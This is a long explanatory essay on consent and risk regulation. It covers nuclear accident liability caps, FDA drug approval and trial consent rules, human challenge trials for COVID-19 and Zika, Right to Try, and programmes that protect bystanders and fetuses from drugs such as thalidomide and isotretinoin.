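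No American accident has yet exhausted the first $500 million. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar accident at one American site would be $47.8 billion, roughly half that amount.

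Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy. Supporters reply that it guarantees compensation that victims might get later, or not at all, through ordinary lawsuits. The critics are right that a cap keeps part of the neighbours' risk out of the price of electricity. It also resembles a waiver that the neighbours never signed, because Congress limited their claims. They cannot insure themselves either, because ordinary American property policies exclude nuclear accidents. But abolishing the cap would not bring the whole risk into the price, because few electricity companies could pay $90 billion. A company bankrupted by one of the worst accidents could not compensate its neighbours in full.

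## Informed consent in drug trials and drug approval

Accident law mostly acts after somebody has been hurt, when there may be too little money to compensate them, while drug regulation tries to act earlier. Under US law, researchers must obtain informed consent from people who enter a trial. To sell the drug afterwards, a company needs FDA approval, which depends on evidence that the drug is safe and effective. Patients cannot waive that requirement by agreeing to the risk, however well they understand it.

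Under approval regulation, nobody may sell a product until an authority has reviewed evidence about it and approved its sale. The American rule for medicines, in the U.S. Code's *Food and Drugs*, forbids anyone to introduce a new drug "into interstate commerce" without an approved application. The rule is worded as a restriction on sellers, but for a patient who can't find a lawful seller, it may have the same effect as a ban on taking the drug.

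### Consent to enter a trial

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send its plans to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. The researchers must then tell every volunteer eight things, listed in eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* (2026):

- that the study is research, what it is for, how long it will last and which procedures are experimental;
- the foreseeable risks and discomforts;
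- any benefits that she or other people can reasonably expect;
- other treatments that might suit her better;
- how far her records will stay confidential, and that the FDA may inspect them;
- if the risk is more than minimal, whether compensation or treatment is available for injuries;
- whom to contact with questions or about an injury;
- that taking part is voluntary, and that she can refuse or leave at any time without penalty.

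Researchers may not use the consent form to ask a trial participant to give up any legal rights or release anyone from liability for negligence. That puts her in a stronger position than a rocket passenger, who has to sign a waiver. But the researchers only have to tell her whether compensation is available for injuries, and they may lawfully say there is none.

Before researchers can enrol anyone, an ethics board of at least five people must approve the study. One member must be a non-scientist, and one must have no other connection with the institution. According to the regulation reproduced by FindLaw (2025), the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits to volunteers, "if any", and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. A board can therefore reject a trial that many informed people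 would be willing to join.

The words "if any" allow a board to approve a dangerous study that offers volunteers no medical benefit, as long as they consent. The rules are much stricter when consent is missing. Researchers may enrol an unconscious patient in a trial of an emergency treatment only if her life is in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and taking part might directly benefit her. They must also consult the local community and publish their plans beforehand. Without consent or any prospect of benefit, the board may approve only minimal-risk research.

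These rules are better evidence that consent matters than the limits on radiation or rocket launches are, because the same boards judge both groups and the cost of protecting them is less likely to explain the difference. One exception that fits less well is that the President may let the armed forces give troops an experimental drug without their consent before a particular operation. But one criterion is that a member who refused the drug could endanger other personnel.

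### How much risk a volunteer may accept

The regulation sets no maximum risk for a consenting adult. When COVID-19 arrived, ethicists argued about whether it should. In March 2020, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) proposed giving about 100 healthy people aged 20 to 45 either a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infecting them with the virus. Researchers would not have to wait, as they do in an ordinary vaccine trial, for some of their thousands of participants to catch the disease. This might save several months at a time when thousands of people were dying every week.

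Eyal and colleagues started from the authority of consent. We already let people fight fires, donate kidneys to relatives and take the first doses of drugs that cannot help them. They also asked whether the risk was as low as possible and whether it fell below any cap there might be on risk in medical research, because they did not think consent was enough on its own. They did not estimate the chance that a volunteer would die. That same week, Robert Verity and colleagues estimated from early cases that the risk of death was about 0.03% for infected people in their twenties and 0.16% for those in their forties. The lower figure is close to the risk of dying from donating a kidney. If 100 people in their twenties had all caught the virus, there would have been about a 97% chance that all of them survived. Healthy volunteers under constant medical care could expect to do better, though nobody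 yet knew about the long-term effects.

Eyal and colleagues argued that the *added* risk would be smaller still, because many volunteers would have caught the virus anyway. If half of them would have caught it, a 3-in-10,000 risk of death becomes an added risk of 1.5 in 10,000. But this argument partly depends on the trial failing. If the trial brought a vaccine forward by several months, some volunteers who would otherwise have caught the virus would have been vaccinated first, so infecting them would have exposed them to a danger they could have avoided.

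A board could instead compare total benefits and risks, but this gives volunteers little protection. In *Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models*, Rohrig, Morrison and colleagues (2023) estimated that a trial with a weakened strain of tuberculosis would give each volunteer a 2.3 to 6.3 in a million chance of dying. Their middle estimate was that such research would save 264,000 lives over ten years by speeding up a better vaccine. That figure rests on very rough assumptions, and one co-author works for 1Day Sooner, which campaigns for challenge trials. But if the benefit were anywhere near that large, a board that only compared totals could approve a trial certain to kill all 100 of its volunteers. Rohrig and colleagues avoid this conclusion by treating a favourable balance as necessary but not sufficient.

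Any upper limit on risk therefore needs another basis. On Feinberg's view, it is hard to justify a limit by concern for a volunteer who understands the danger and accepts it. The bioethicist David Resnik has proposed that healthy volunteers should face no more than a 1% chance of serious harm, such as death, permanent disability or severe illness. The risk of death in the COVID-19 proposal was far below that limit. But Verity and colleagues estimated that about 1% of infected people in their twenties would need hospital treatment, which would put the proposal at the limit if needing hospital treatment counted as severe illness.

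One argument for a cap on risk to volunteers is that a death can damage public trust and delay research that other people need. Another is that people who accept a very high risk may not be thinking clearly. Neither argument favours 1% over 0.5% or 2%. Both support a strong presumption against very dangerous trials better than they support a fixed limit, particularly since people are allowed to donate kidneys and climb Everest.

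Britain did not run a COVID-19 challenge trial until 2021, after vaccines were already in use. Researchers gave the virus to 36 volunteers aged 18 to 29. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill.

### What the FDA needs before it approves a drug

Drug trials usually have three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to perhaps 20 to 80 people, often healthy and paid, to find a tolerable dose and look for side effects. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and gives a first indication of whether the drug works. In Phase 3, researchers typically assign several hundred to several thousand patients at random to either the drug or a comparison treatment.

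Since 1962, companies have had to show that a drug is effective as well as safe. The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, meaning well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. For decades the FDA normally expected two such studies. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that one would usually be enough if other evidence confirmed it. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. The "confirmatory evidence" could come from trials in a related disease, similar drugs or knowledge of how the disease works. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former FDA officials were worried about how the agency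 had made and announced the policy. The consumer group Public Citizen complained that Prasad and Makary had predicted a surge in drug development without citing evidence.

Draft guidance followed in June. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that the draft keeps the legal standard but changes how the FDA intends to apply it. How much this matters depends on how many of the drugs being tested work. Under the usual statistical threshold, an ineffective drug has a 1-in-40 chance of passing a trial by luck. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, 100 of which work, and a working drug has a 90% chance of passing. One trial each would pass 90 working drugs and about 22 ineffective ones, so a fifth of the drugs that passed would be ineffective. If each drug had to pass two trials, that share would fall below 1%.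 But if half of the 1,000 drugs worked, only about 3% of those that passed a single trial would be ineffective. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA addresses this in the draft, warning that the usual threshold may be too lax for a drug that seemed unlikely to work before the trial. Confirmatory evidence has to replace the second trial, and some of the permitted kinds are much weaker than a trial.

A drug must be safe as well as effective to be approved. The FDA's draft *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) points out that every drug has adverse effects, so calling a drug safe means judging that its benefits outweigh its risks when people use it as the label directs. A more dangerous drug may need a larger and more certain benefit. The FDA makes this judgement for patients in general, but each patient has to decide for herself. A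 drug that is a bad choice for most people with a disease can be a good one for somebody who is desperate to get back to work.

The FDA has several ways to narrow that gap. It approves the label, which sets out who should take the drug, at what dose and with what warnings. It can make the drug available only on prescription, so that a doctor must also agree. For some of the most dangerous drugs it requires a safety programme, which may involve training doctors, registering patients or having patients sign a form. It also monitors drugs after approval, because trials miss rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 1,000, there is about a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 people given it in a trial will die from it.

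### Two drugs that patients helped to bring back

Alosetron, sold as Lotronex, treats irritable bowel syndrome with severe diarrhoea in women. The disease can severely disrupt work and social life but almost never kills. The FDA approved the drug in February 2000. By November, according to the FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information*, there had been at least 49 cases of ischaemic colitis, in which the bowel loses its blood supply, and 21 of serious complications from constipation. Some patients died, and the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, withdrew the drug that month. Public Citizen's *Letter on Dangers of Alosetron (Lotronex)* reported 141 severe cases and five deaths by the end of the year, while California Healthline's *FDA Allows Irritable Bowel Syndrome Drug Lotronex to Return to Market* cites an FDA conclusion that the drug had probably caused 163 hospitalisations and seven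 deaths.

Thousands of patients protested, many saying that nothing else had helped. In *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* (2000), Woodcock replied for the FDA that the agency had offered to keep alosetron (Lotronex) on sale under restrictions, but that Glaxo Wellcome had chosen to withdraw it. In June 2002 the FDA allowed the drug back with restricted distribution, the first time it had done so for a drug withdrawn for safety reasons. An FDA official quoted in BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002) said there had been "a lot of pressure not to do it" but that patients' demand was strong.

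About 3 in 1,000 women who took alosetron for six months developed ischaemic colitis. Whether the drug is worth that risk depends heavily on how irritable bowel syndrome affects a particular woman's life, and patients' letters gave the FDA evidence of this that the trials had not fully captured.

For years, women taking alosetron had to sign a form acknowledging its risks. The FDA has since abolished the safety programme that required the form (in 2023, according to *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies*). The agency explained that reports of serious harm had been stable since 2002, that doctors understood the dangers, and that fewer people were taking the drug. So the FDA had used the form as one way to keep the drug's benefits above its risks, and dropped it once it judged that the label and ordinary prescribing could do this. Women taking the drug still have to consent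 to treatment, as every patient does, but the FDA no longer requires them to sign a special form.

Natalizumab, the multiple sclerosis drug that returned in 2006 after patients testified in its favour, carries a more serious risk, and patients had less information about it. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, published on the day of its return, told patients that nobody could predict who would get PML, that it had no known treatment, and that the effect of long-term use was unknown. Doctors had to order a brain scan before the first infusion and examine patients at three months, at six months and every six months after that.

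The risk of PML proved higher than the rate of about 1 in 1,000 seen in the trials. *New Algorithms Improving PML Risk Stratification in MS Patients Treated With Natalizumab* puts it at about 1 in 250 treated patients. *Progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy genetic risk variants for pharmacovigilance of immunosuppressant therapies* (Berger and Hartung, 2023) reports 895 cases and 215 recorded deaths by July 2022. The risk rises with time, which partly explains the higher rate. Temple shows that among patients who carried antibodies to the virus but had never taken immune-suppressing drugs, the risk rose from under 1 in 1,000 in the first two years to 7 in 1,000 in the fifth and sixth.

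A woman who signed up in 2006 could not have known these figures. Her consent was still informed in an important sense, because the FDA had told her plainly what it did not know, and she could reconsider every month as the evidence came in. Her consent stayed informed only as long as the new evidence reached her. In the research that Smith and Langdon reviewed, only 29.3% of patients correctly answered a question about how much a weakened immune system raised the risk.

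### Why the law does not leave it to the patient

In both cases the FDA listened to informed patients and then made its own decision. The simplest defence of giving it the last word is that neither patients nor their doctors can easily tell whether a drug works. A patient can see whether her headache goes away, but if she takes a pill to prevent a heart attack and doesn't have one, she has learned almost nothing, because she probably wouldn't have had one that year anyway. After the 1962 law, the FDA and the National Academy of Sciences reviewed 3,443 products that had come onto the market when companies only had to show safety, and judged 1,051 of them ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing these drugs for years to patients who were presumably willing to take them.

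Before anyone can publish the facts about a drug, as a supporter of free choice might suggest, someone has to discover them, which is extremely expensive. Rohrig and colleagues mention a rotavirus vaccine trial that cost more than $100 million and a tuberculosis vaccine trial expected to cost $550 million. If a million patients could use a drug, a $100 million trial would cost $100 each, which most of them would happily pay to learn whether it worked. But each patient would get the same information whether or not she paid, so few would volunteer to pay. Nor would many patients join a trial with a 50% chance of receiving a placebo if they could buy the drug at a pharmacy. Approval regulation solves both problems by making sales depend on the trial. Because the evidence then benefits every later patient, the restriction is only partly paternalistic.

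Very sick people are also easy to exploit. In the 1970s thousands of Americans with cancer took laetrile, a substance made from apricot stones. Terminally ill patients sued for access to it, arguing that "safe" and "effective" meant nothing to people who were dying anyway. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), reasoning that a drug is unsafe even for a dying patient if no possibility of benefit offsets its dangers. Researchers later gave laetrile to 178 cancer patients and found that it did not help them and raised some patients' blood cyanide to dangerous levels.

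Even a follower of Feinberg could accept most of this, because a patient who is deceived or has no facts to go on has not made a fully voluntary choice. The hard case is a patient who knows there is little evidence for the drug, has no false beliefs about the seller, and still wants it.

### The right to self-medicate

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan defends that patient in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017). She compares two people with diabetes who both understand the risks of their choices. One refuses the insulin her doctor recommends and tries to manage with diet and exercise. The other wants insulin although his doctor recommends diet and exercise. The law protects her choice, even if it is likely to kill her, but lets a doctor block his. Flanigan argues that patients know their own values and have authority over their own bodies, and that these usual reasons for respecting a refusal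 apply equally when a patient wants a treatment. She would therefore let adults buy most drugs without a prescription, and the FDA would certify drugs but could not ban them. She makes an exception for antibiotics, because their overuse endangers other people.

One objection is that the two choices involve different rights. Giving the woman insulin would mean injecting her against her will, while refusing to supply the man does nothing to his body. This is a good reason why no doctor or company has to provide a drug on demand, but it does not explain why the state may stop a company that wants to sell to him. Stopping that sale is paternalistic in the same way as a ban on making cigarettes.

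A harder problem for Flanigan's proposal is that some companies would not pay for trials if they could sell uncertified drugs. She can answer that hospitals and insurers would refuse to pay for uncertified drugs, so companies would still have a reason to run trials. American medicine offers a partial test of this answer, because doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has never assessed. A 2006 study by Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford found that such uses accounted for about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs, and that about three-quarters of them had little or no scientific support. Insurers evidently paid for many of these. Many patients benefit from this freedom, but it has not produced much evidence, so it would be risky to rely on certification alone for new drugs.

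### The cost of waiting

Approval regulation also harms people, but its victims are harder to identify than those of a bad drug. A patient who dies because a good drug is still under review usually never learns that the drug existed. The economist Milton Friedman thought this made the FDA too cautious, because officials are blamed for deaths from drugs they approved but not for deaths caused by delay.

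Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1973. About 40 new drugs a year had reached the American market in the decade before the law, but only about 16 a year in the years after it. To see whether the law had mainly kept out useless drugs, Peltzman looked at demand for the earlier ones. He reasoned that if many of them had been useless, demand for them should have fallen as doctors learned from experience. He saw little sign of this. He concluded that the law had blocked good and bad drugs alike, and that consumers' net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on all their drug purchases.

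Critics disputed both halves of the argument. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins replied in the same journal in 1975 that sales are a poor measure of whether a drug works. Peltzman's method assumed that doctors could learn whether a drug worked by using it. Supporters of the law denied this, and the 1,051 ineffective products suggest that they had a point. Others noted that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and also fell in countries without the new law. In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain between the early and late 1960s. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, American regulation roughly halved the productivity of research, which is a large effect but much smaller than the raw decline suggests.

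Later research looked at how long the FDA takes to review applications after trials end. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers and work faster. Science-Based Medicine, a medical blog that strongly defends the FDA against its libertarian critics, quotes a summary of a study of faster access by University of Chicago economists. According to the summary, faster access saved between 180,000 and 310,000 years of life, while 56,000 were lost to drugs that later left the market for safety reasons. The blog objects that the study probably confuses correlation with causation, and that some other studies have linked faster approval to more adverse reactions, though the evidence is mixed. It is more dismissive of another calculation, which attributes a loss of 282,000 years of life to a five-year delay in a lung cancer drug that cures 1% of patients, because this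 only models a hypothetical delay.

The user-fee study is reasonable evidence that slow administrative review causes deaths. It does not support selling untested drugs, because every drug in it had already been through trials. Peltzman's challenge to the effectiveness requirement goes much further but rests on weaker evidence.

### Access before approval

Seriously ill patients have gone to court and to Congress to try to get drugs before they are approved. Abigail Burroughs, a university student with head and neck cancer, died in 2001, aged 21, after failing to get into trials of experimental drugs her doctor thought might help. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which argued that the US Constitution gives terminally ill adults a right to buy drugs that have passed Phase 1 if they have no approved options left. In 2006 a panel of three federal appeals judges agreed by two to one, but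 the full court reversed that decision by eight to two in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007).

The Alliance had compared taking an experimental drug to killing an attacker in self-defence. Judge Griffith replied for the majority that self-defence covers only necessary measures, and that nobody can call a drug necessary while its safety and effectiveness are unknown. He found no right to such drugs in American history and tradition, and left the matter to Congress. Judge Rogers dissented, arguing that the court had misdescribed the right at stake, which she saw as a person's right to try to save her own life. Her description is closer to what the patients wanted, but roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval, so a drug that has only passed Phase 1 is much more likely to fail than to save the patient.

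The Right to Try Act of 2018 is the closest American drug law comes to letting consent replace approval. Congress passed it after about 40 states had enacted similar laws. A patient qualifies for a drug under the Act if she has a life-threatening disease, has exhausted the approved treatments and cannot join a trial of the drug. The drug must have completed Phase 1 and still be in development. The patient has to give written informed consent, but neither the FDA nor an ethics board has to agree.

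Companies must report each year on their use of the Right to Try Act, and they have used it very little. Patti Zettler, a law professor and former government lawyer who is critical of the Act, explains why in Notice & Comment's *Beyond Psychedelics*. Patients could already get experimental drugs through expanded access, a scheme companies still use far more often. The Act removed the need for FDA authorisation, but this had rarely been the obstacle, because the FDA authorises almost every expanded access request, usually within hours or days. Companies can still refuse requests under either scheme, and they often have good reasons to, such as a limited supply or the fear that a death outside their trials will count against the drug.

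In April 2026 President Trump ordered the FDA to help patients get psychedelic drugs for serious mental illness. The order told the agency to give suitable psychedelics vouchers that cut review time from about six months to one or two, and to work with the Drug Enforcement Administration on access under Right to Try. It named ibogaine, a plant-based drug that can cause fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm. About a week later, the FDA issued three vouchers and allowed the first trial of an ibogaine compound under its rules to begin. Notice & Comment points out that the trial also matters for Right to Try, because a drug cannot qualify until it has completed Phase 1.

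The order did not change the standard for approval, and it did not mention expanded access, which at least one psychedelics company had already used successfully. Zettler mainly worries that it singled out a particular group of products. Earlier presidents had ordered the FDA to speed up reviews during drug shortages, for example, but those orders could apply to any medicine. If political favour decides which drugs get a quick review, a patient's consent becomes less informed, because she can no longer take approval as a sign that the FDA has examined the evidence carefully.

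## Medicines and trials that endanger people who did not take part

A cancer patient who takes an unproven drug mostly endangers herself, but some trials could also endanger people outside them. In 2016 the US military's Walter Reed Army Institute of Research and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) received a proposal to test a vaccine by infecting healthy volunteers with Zika virus, which was then spreading through the Americas. Zika usually causes mild illness or none in adults, but if a woman catches it during pregnancy, her child may have severe brain damage.

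The two institutes asked an independent panel of nine people, chaired by the bioethicist Seema Shah, whether such a trial could be ethical. The panel's report, *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017), concluded that a trial could be ethical in principle but was not yet justified. The known risks to volunteers were not the main obstacle. The worst was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis and occasionally death, which followed an estimated 1.1 to 2.3 of every 10,000 infections. The panel thought this roughly comparable to the risks that healthy people accept in Phase 1 drug trials, though it stressed how little anyone knew about Zika.

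### Zika and the near-zero standard

A volunteer could pass Zika on through sex, donated blood or a mosquito that bit her and then somebody else. A pregnant woman could pass it to her fetus. The virus might also spread in ways nobody had identified, since a man in Utah had caught it from his father and doctors could not explain how.

Estimates of the danger to a fetus varied widely. A registry of more than 400 infected pregnant women in the United States and its territories found birth defects in 6% of cases, and in 11% when the woman was infected in the first three months of pregnancy. A Brazilian study put the figures at 42% and 55%. At least 13 babies in Brazil seemed normal at birth but developed abnormally small heads within a year.

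No one knew how long a volunteer would stay infectious, either. Researchers had found the virus in semen up to 93 days after infection, and one woman had caught it from a partner infected at least 34 days earlier. Most challenge trials confine volunteers for no more than ten days.

The panel concluded that risks to third parties "are only reasonable if they can be reduced to near-zero", but it did not put a number on "near-zero". It chose this standard mainly because third parties generally cannot know about such risks, protect themselves or consent. It also feared that harm to a bystander would make the public less willing to join later vaccine trials. The panel arrived at "near-zero" partly by looking at malaria and dengue trials, which could meet that standard by isolating volunteers until they tested negative. These trials are good evidence that the standard is often achievable, but they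 do not establish that a slightly larger risk would be wrong.

Separately, the panel found that the trial would not be valuable enough at that time. Researchers could learn about the virus from animals and from natural infections. A challenge trial might speed up a vaccine, as one had for dengue by an estimated 18 months. But several Zika vaccine studies were already under way, and the panel found no sign that companies or government agencies would wait for a challenge trial's results before making decisions. The case for a trial would be strongest if the epidemic faded, because ordinary vaccine trials need places where many people are catching the disease.

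Two of the investigators who had hoped to run the trial were angry, and one told the *New York Times* that the consultation had "slammed the door on progress". Two panel members replied in The Hastings Center's *Navigating Ethics Review of Human Infection Trials With Zika* that their judgement of the trial's value was made in February 2017 and could change.

It did change, because Zika almost stopped circulating later that year. According to *Peculiarities of Zika Immunity and Vaccine Development*, the US National Institutes of Health then reconsidered and decided a challenge trial would be useful. Reuters' *Scientists infect volunteers with Zika in hunt for vaccines, treatments* reported that US regulators and the World Health Organization had judged the new design safe and scientifically important.

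A team at Johns Hopkins University enrolled women first, as the panel had suggested. Zika harms fetuses, and a male volunteer might infect a female partner who never joined the trial, whereas researchers can give a female volunteer pregnancy tests and contraception. Under the rules in NIAID's *Evaluation of Two Zika Viruses for Use in Controlled Human Infection Models*, volunteers had to spend at least nine days in a hospital unit. The researchers excluded women who were pregnant, breastfeeding or planning a pregnancy, and anyone with definite plans to visit a region where Zika or dengue was common. Women had to use condoms or another barrier method for 56 days after the injection, and men for 90.

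Healio's *Researchers infect women with Zika virus to help find a vaccine* (2023) gives the first results. Twenty women received the virus and eight received a placebo. All 20 became infected and had mild illness. They stayed in hospital until they were free of the virus. The team then began a similar study in men. Another trial, listed in NIAID's *Evaluation of the Protective Efficacy of TV003 or Previous Zika Infection*, is testing whether a dengue vaccine or an earlier Zika infection protects people against the virus.

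The precautions relied partly on volunteers keeping their promises after they went home, so a small risk remained. Still, the standard only delayed this research and did not end it. It is hard to say how much harm the delay did, because doubts about the 2016 proposal's value would have been enough for the panel to advise against it.

### A gap in the research rules

No American rule required the panel's standard. As Steel pointed out, the rules neither cap the risk to outsiders nor require their consent. *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), which summarises a workshop held by the US Office for Human Research Protections, notes that the main federal rules mention only two kinds of third party, fetuses and breastfeeding infants. Under these rules, ethics boards should also not consider the long-range effects of applying what a study discovers. Some boards take this to mean that they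 should ignore all risks to third parties, although infecting a neighbour is an effect of the study itself and not of the knowledge it produces.

Speakers at the workshop gave many examples of people who fall into this gap. A university might pay students to live in rooms where recycled water supplies the showers and toilets, and warn them not to drink it, but a visiting friend would get no warning. In trials of possible HIV cures, researchers ask volunteers to stop their usual drugs, because they can only tell whether a cure has worked by seeing whether the virus comes back. If it does, the volunteer can infect a sexual partner. Donn Colby, a doctor who works on such trials, knew of two volunteers who had infected their regular partners, even though the researchers had counselled those partners.

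In UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, Shah complained that "no one is on the hook" for bystanders. She and seven other members of the Zika panel suggested a remedy in *Contentious risks demand a new approach* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, *Science*, 2018). Agencies that fund research would keep a national list of scientists, doctors, ethicists, policy experts and patient representatives. The agencies would identify proposals that had contentious risks and uncertain value to society, and that posed a substantial risk to bystanders who could not protect themselves. A small group from the list would advise on whether the trial should go ahead and with what precautions, and would publish its opinion. This would at least make somebody responsible, but a funding agency may want the research to happen, and a company that pays for its own trial could avoid the process.

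### Participants and bystanders as moral equals

The legal scholar and bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch, who also served on the Zika panel, has argued that participants and bystanders are moral equals. If they are, it is hard to defend rules that protect participants in detail but barely mention bystanders. But she pointed out at the workshop that this equality also counts against the near-zero standard. US rules sometimes let researchers study people without their consent, provided the risk is "minimal", meaning no greater than the risks of daily life. If those people may be exposed to minimal risk, it is hard to see why bystanders should be entitled to almost none.

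Fernandez Lynch then asked whether even the minimal-risk limit was too strict. Accident law generally lets people endanger others without asking, as long as they take reasonable care. What counts as reasonable depends on the value of the activity, whether there is a safer way to do it, and whether the people at risk could protect themselves. She argued that if research is no different from other useful activities, the same test could apply to bystanders and to participants who have not consented.

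Shah agreed that there is no good moral distinction between bystanders and participants who have not consented, but she wanted an upper limit on risk for both. She was particularly worried about unfamiliar risks. People know that drivers sometimes hit pedestrians, so they look before crossing. But somebody in Baltimore who has never visited a country with Zika would have no reason to think that a new boyfriend might be carrying it.

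Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, distinguishes research subjects from bystanders. Researchers use their subjects as a means of getting results, so they normally need the subjects' consent before exposing them to any substantial risk. Bystanders may also be endangered, but they are not being used. On this view, it is worse to infect an unconscious patient as part of an experiment than to run a trial that carries an equal risk of accidentally infecting a volunteer's partner. That seems right as a judgment of the researcher's conduct, but it is less helpful for setting a limit on the risk to bystanders, because the infected partner is harmed just as much as the patient and the researcher could foresee both infections.

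### Is the near-zero standard too strict?

Suppose a Zika trial has a 1-in-100 chance of causing one child to be born with brain damage, and a 1-in-10 chance of bringing forward a vaccine in time to prevent 100 such births. On average, the trial would cause 0.01 of these births and prevent 10. A standard that allows only near-zero risk to bystanders would forbid it, because a 1-in-100 chance of harming a child this badly is not near zero. Yet the children the trial would save could not have consented to catching Zika either. Frowe (2020) argues in *Bystanders, risks, and consent* that the permissible risk to bystanders should depend on what a trial is likely to achieve, which the near-zero standard does not take into account.

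Defenders can reply that researchers would be responsible for a child harmed by their trial in a way they are not for children harmed by mosquitoes. They can also question the figures, because the harm to a bystander may be fairly easy to foresee, while the benefit depends on the vaccine working, on companies using the results and on no other study getting there first. Researchers who want to run a trial are likely to overestimate that benefit. The panel members who wrote for The Hastings Center added that exposing bystanders could slow progress by damaging trust in other studies.

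These are good reasons to be sceptical of large promised benefits, but not to ignore well-supported ones. The benefits also depend on where the trial takes place. People in Baltimore had little to gain from a Zika vaccine, whereas a pregnant woman in an affected part of Brazil might have faced less danger overall if a trial nearby brought a vaccine sooner. By Hansson's idea of a fair exchange of risks, a trial in Brazil would therefore be easier to justify. But the panel found practical objections to holding a trial where Zika was spreading, including the danger that volunteers would restart an outbreak through local mosquitoes.

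When COVID-19 arrived, a group including Shah and Fernandez Lynch proposed a more flexible rule for challenge trials, which did not require risks to third parties to be near zero. OHRP quotes their view that these risks should be minimised, reasonable in relation to the value of the research and below an upper limit. This rule is easier to defend than the Zika standard because it allows more risk when a trial could save many lives, but still sets a limit that no benefit can override.

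Another objection is that protecting bystanders makes life harder for volunteers. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings* points out that strict isolation is a significant burden and may affect volunteers' mental health. Isolation also conflicts with their right to leave a trial at any time. If a volunteer wants to go home while infectious, researchers must either let her endanger other people or find a legal way to keep her in isolation.

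Volunteers can agree to isolation and be paid for it, but their neighbours never chose to be exposed to infection. This is a persuasive reason to isolate volunteers if researchers explain beforehand that leaving early may not be possible. Less burdensome precautions are sometimes available too. Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020), in *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies*, describe malaria trials held in cities that have no mosquitoes able to carry the disease. They also interviewed scientists about places where a disease is already common. One African scientist thought most of the added risk to bystanders there was "more academic than real". A European scientist called it "a drop in the ocean that can result in death" and said researchers should prevent it because they can.

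In HIV cure trials, the danger to volunteers' partners is much harder to remove. Researchers could protect partners better by restarting treatment at the first trace of the virus, but they might then never learn whether a volunteer's body could have controlled it. They also cannot reasonably confine volunteers for months, so they exclude people who are likely to have unprotected sex, test volunteers often and offer their partners preventive drugs. A partner who knows about the trial and takes those drugs is much better protected than one who has been told nothing, but telling a partner about the trial may reveal that the volunteer has HIV.

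### Drugs that can damage a fetus

Researchers can watch 28 volunteers closely, but thousands or millions of people may take an approved drug at home. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and pregnant women in many countries took it for morning sickness. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children, many of whom were born with shortened or missing limbs. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up its approval, and Congress passed the 1962 drug law partly because of the scandal.

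The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, and later for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Only registered doctors and pharmacies may supply it, and no more than 28 days' worth at a time. Women who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests and normally use two forms of contraception. Men must use condoms, because the drug gets into semen. The patient's consent is not enough, because the person in most danger is a child who does not yet exist. Since 2007 the FDA has had explicit legal power to make safety programmes like this one a condition of sale.

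The programme has worked well. About 124,000 patients joined in roughly its first six years, and it recorded only a handful of pregnancies. There were so few partly because most people who take thalidomide are too old to have children. Only about 6,000 of those patients were women who could become pregnant.

Isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne first sold as Accutane, is a harder case because many of its patients are young women. If a woman takes it while pregnant, her baby has a roughly 20% to 35% chance of a serious birth defect. After weaker programmes had failed to prevent enough pregnancies, the FDA introduced iPLEDGE in 2006. It requires patients to register and women to have a negative pregnancy test before receiving each month's supply.

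A 2011 study by Shin and colleagues compared the new programme with the previous one among patients of a large Californian health system. Among women who could become pregnant, pregnancies fell from 3.1 to 2.7 per 1,000 courses of treatment, a difference that could be due to chance. Reports to the FDA of pregnancies during treatment peaked at 768 in 2006 and were still between 200 and about 300 a year in the 2010s. Pregnancy tests can keep women from starting the drug while pregnant, but women can still conceive during treatment.

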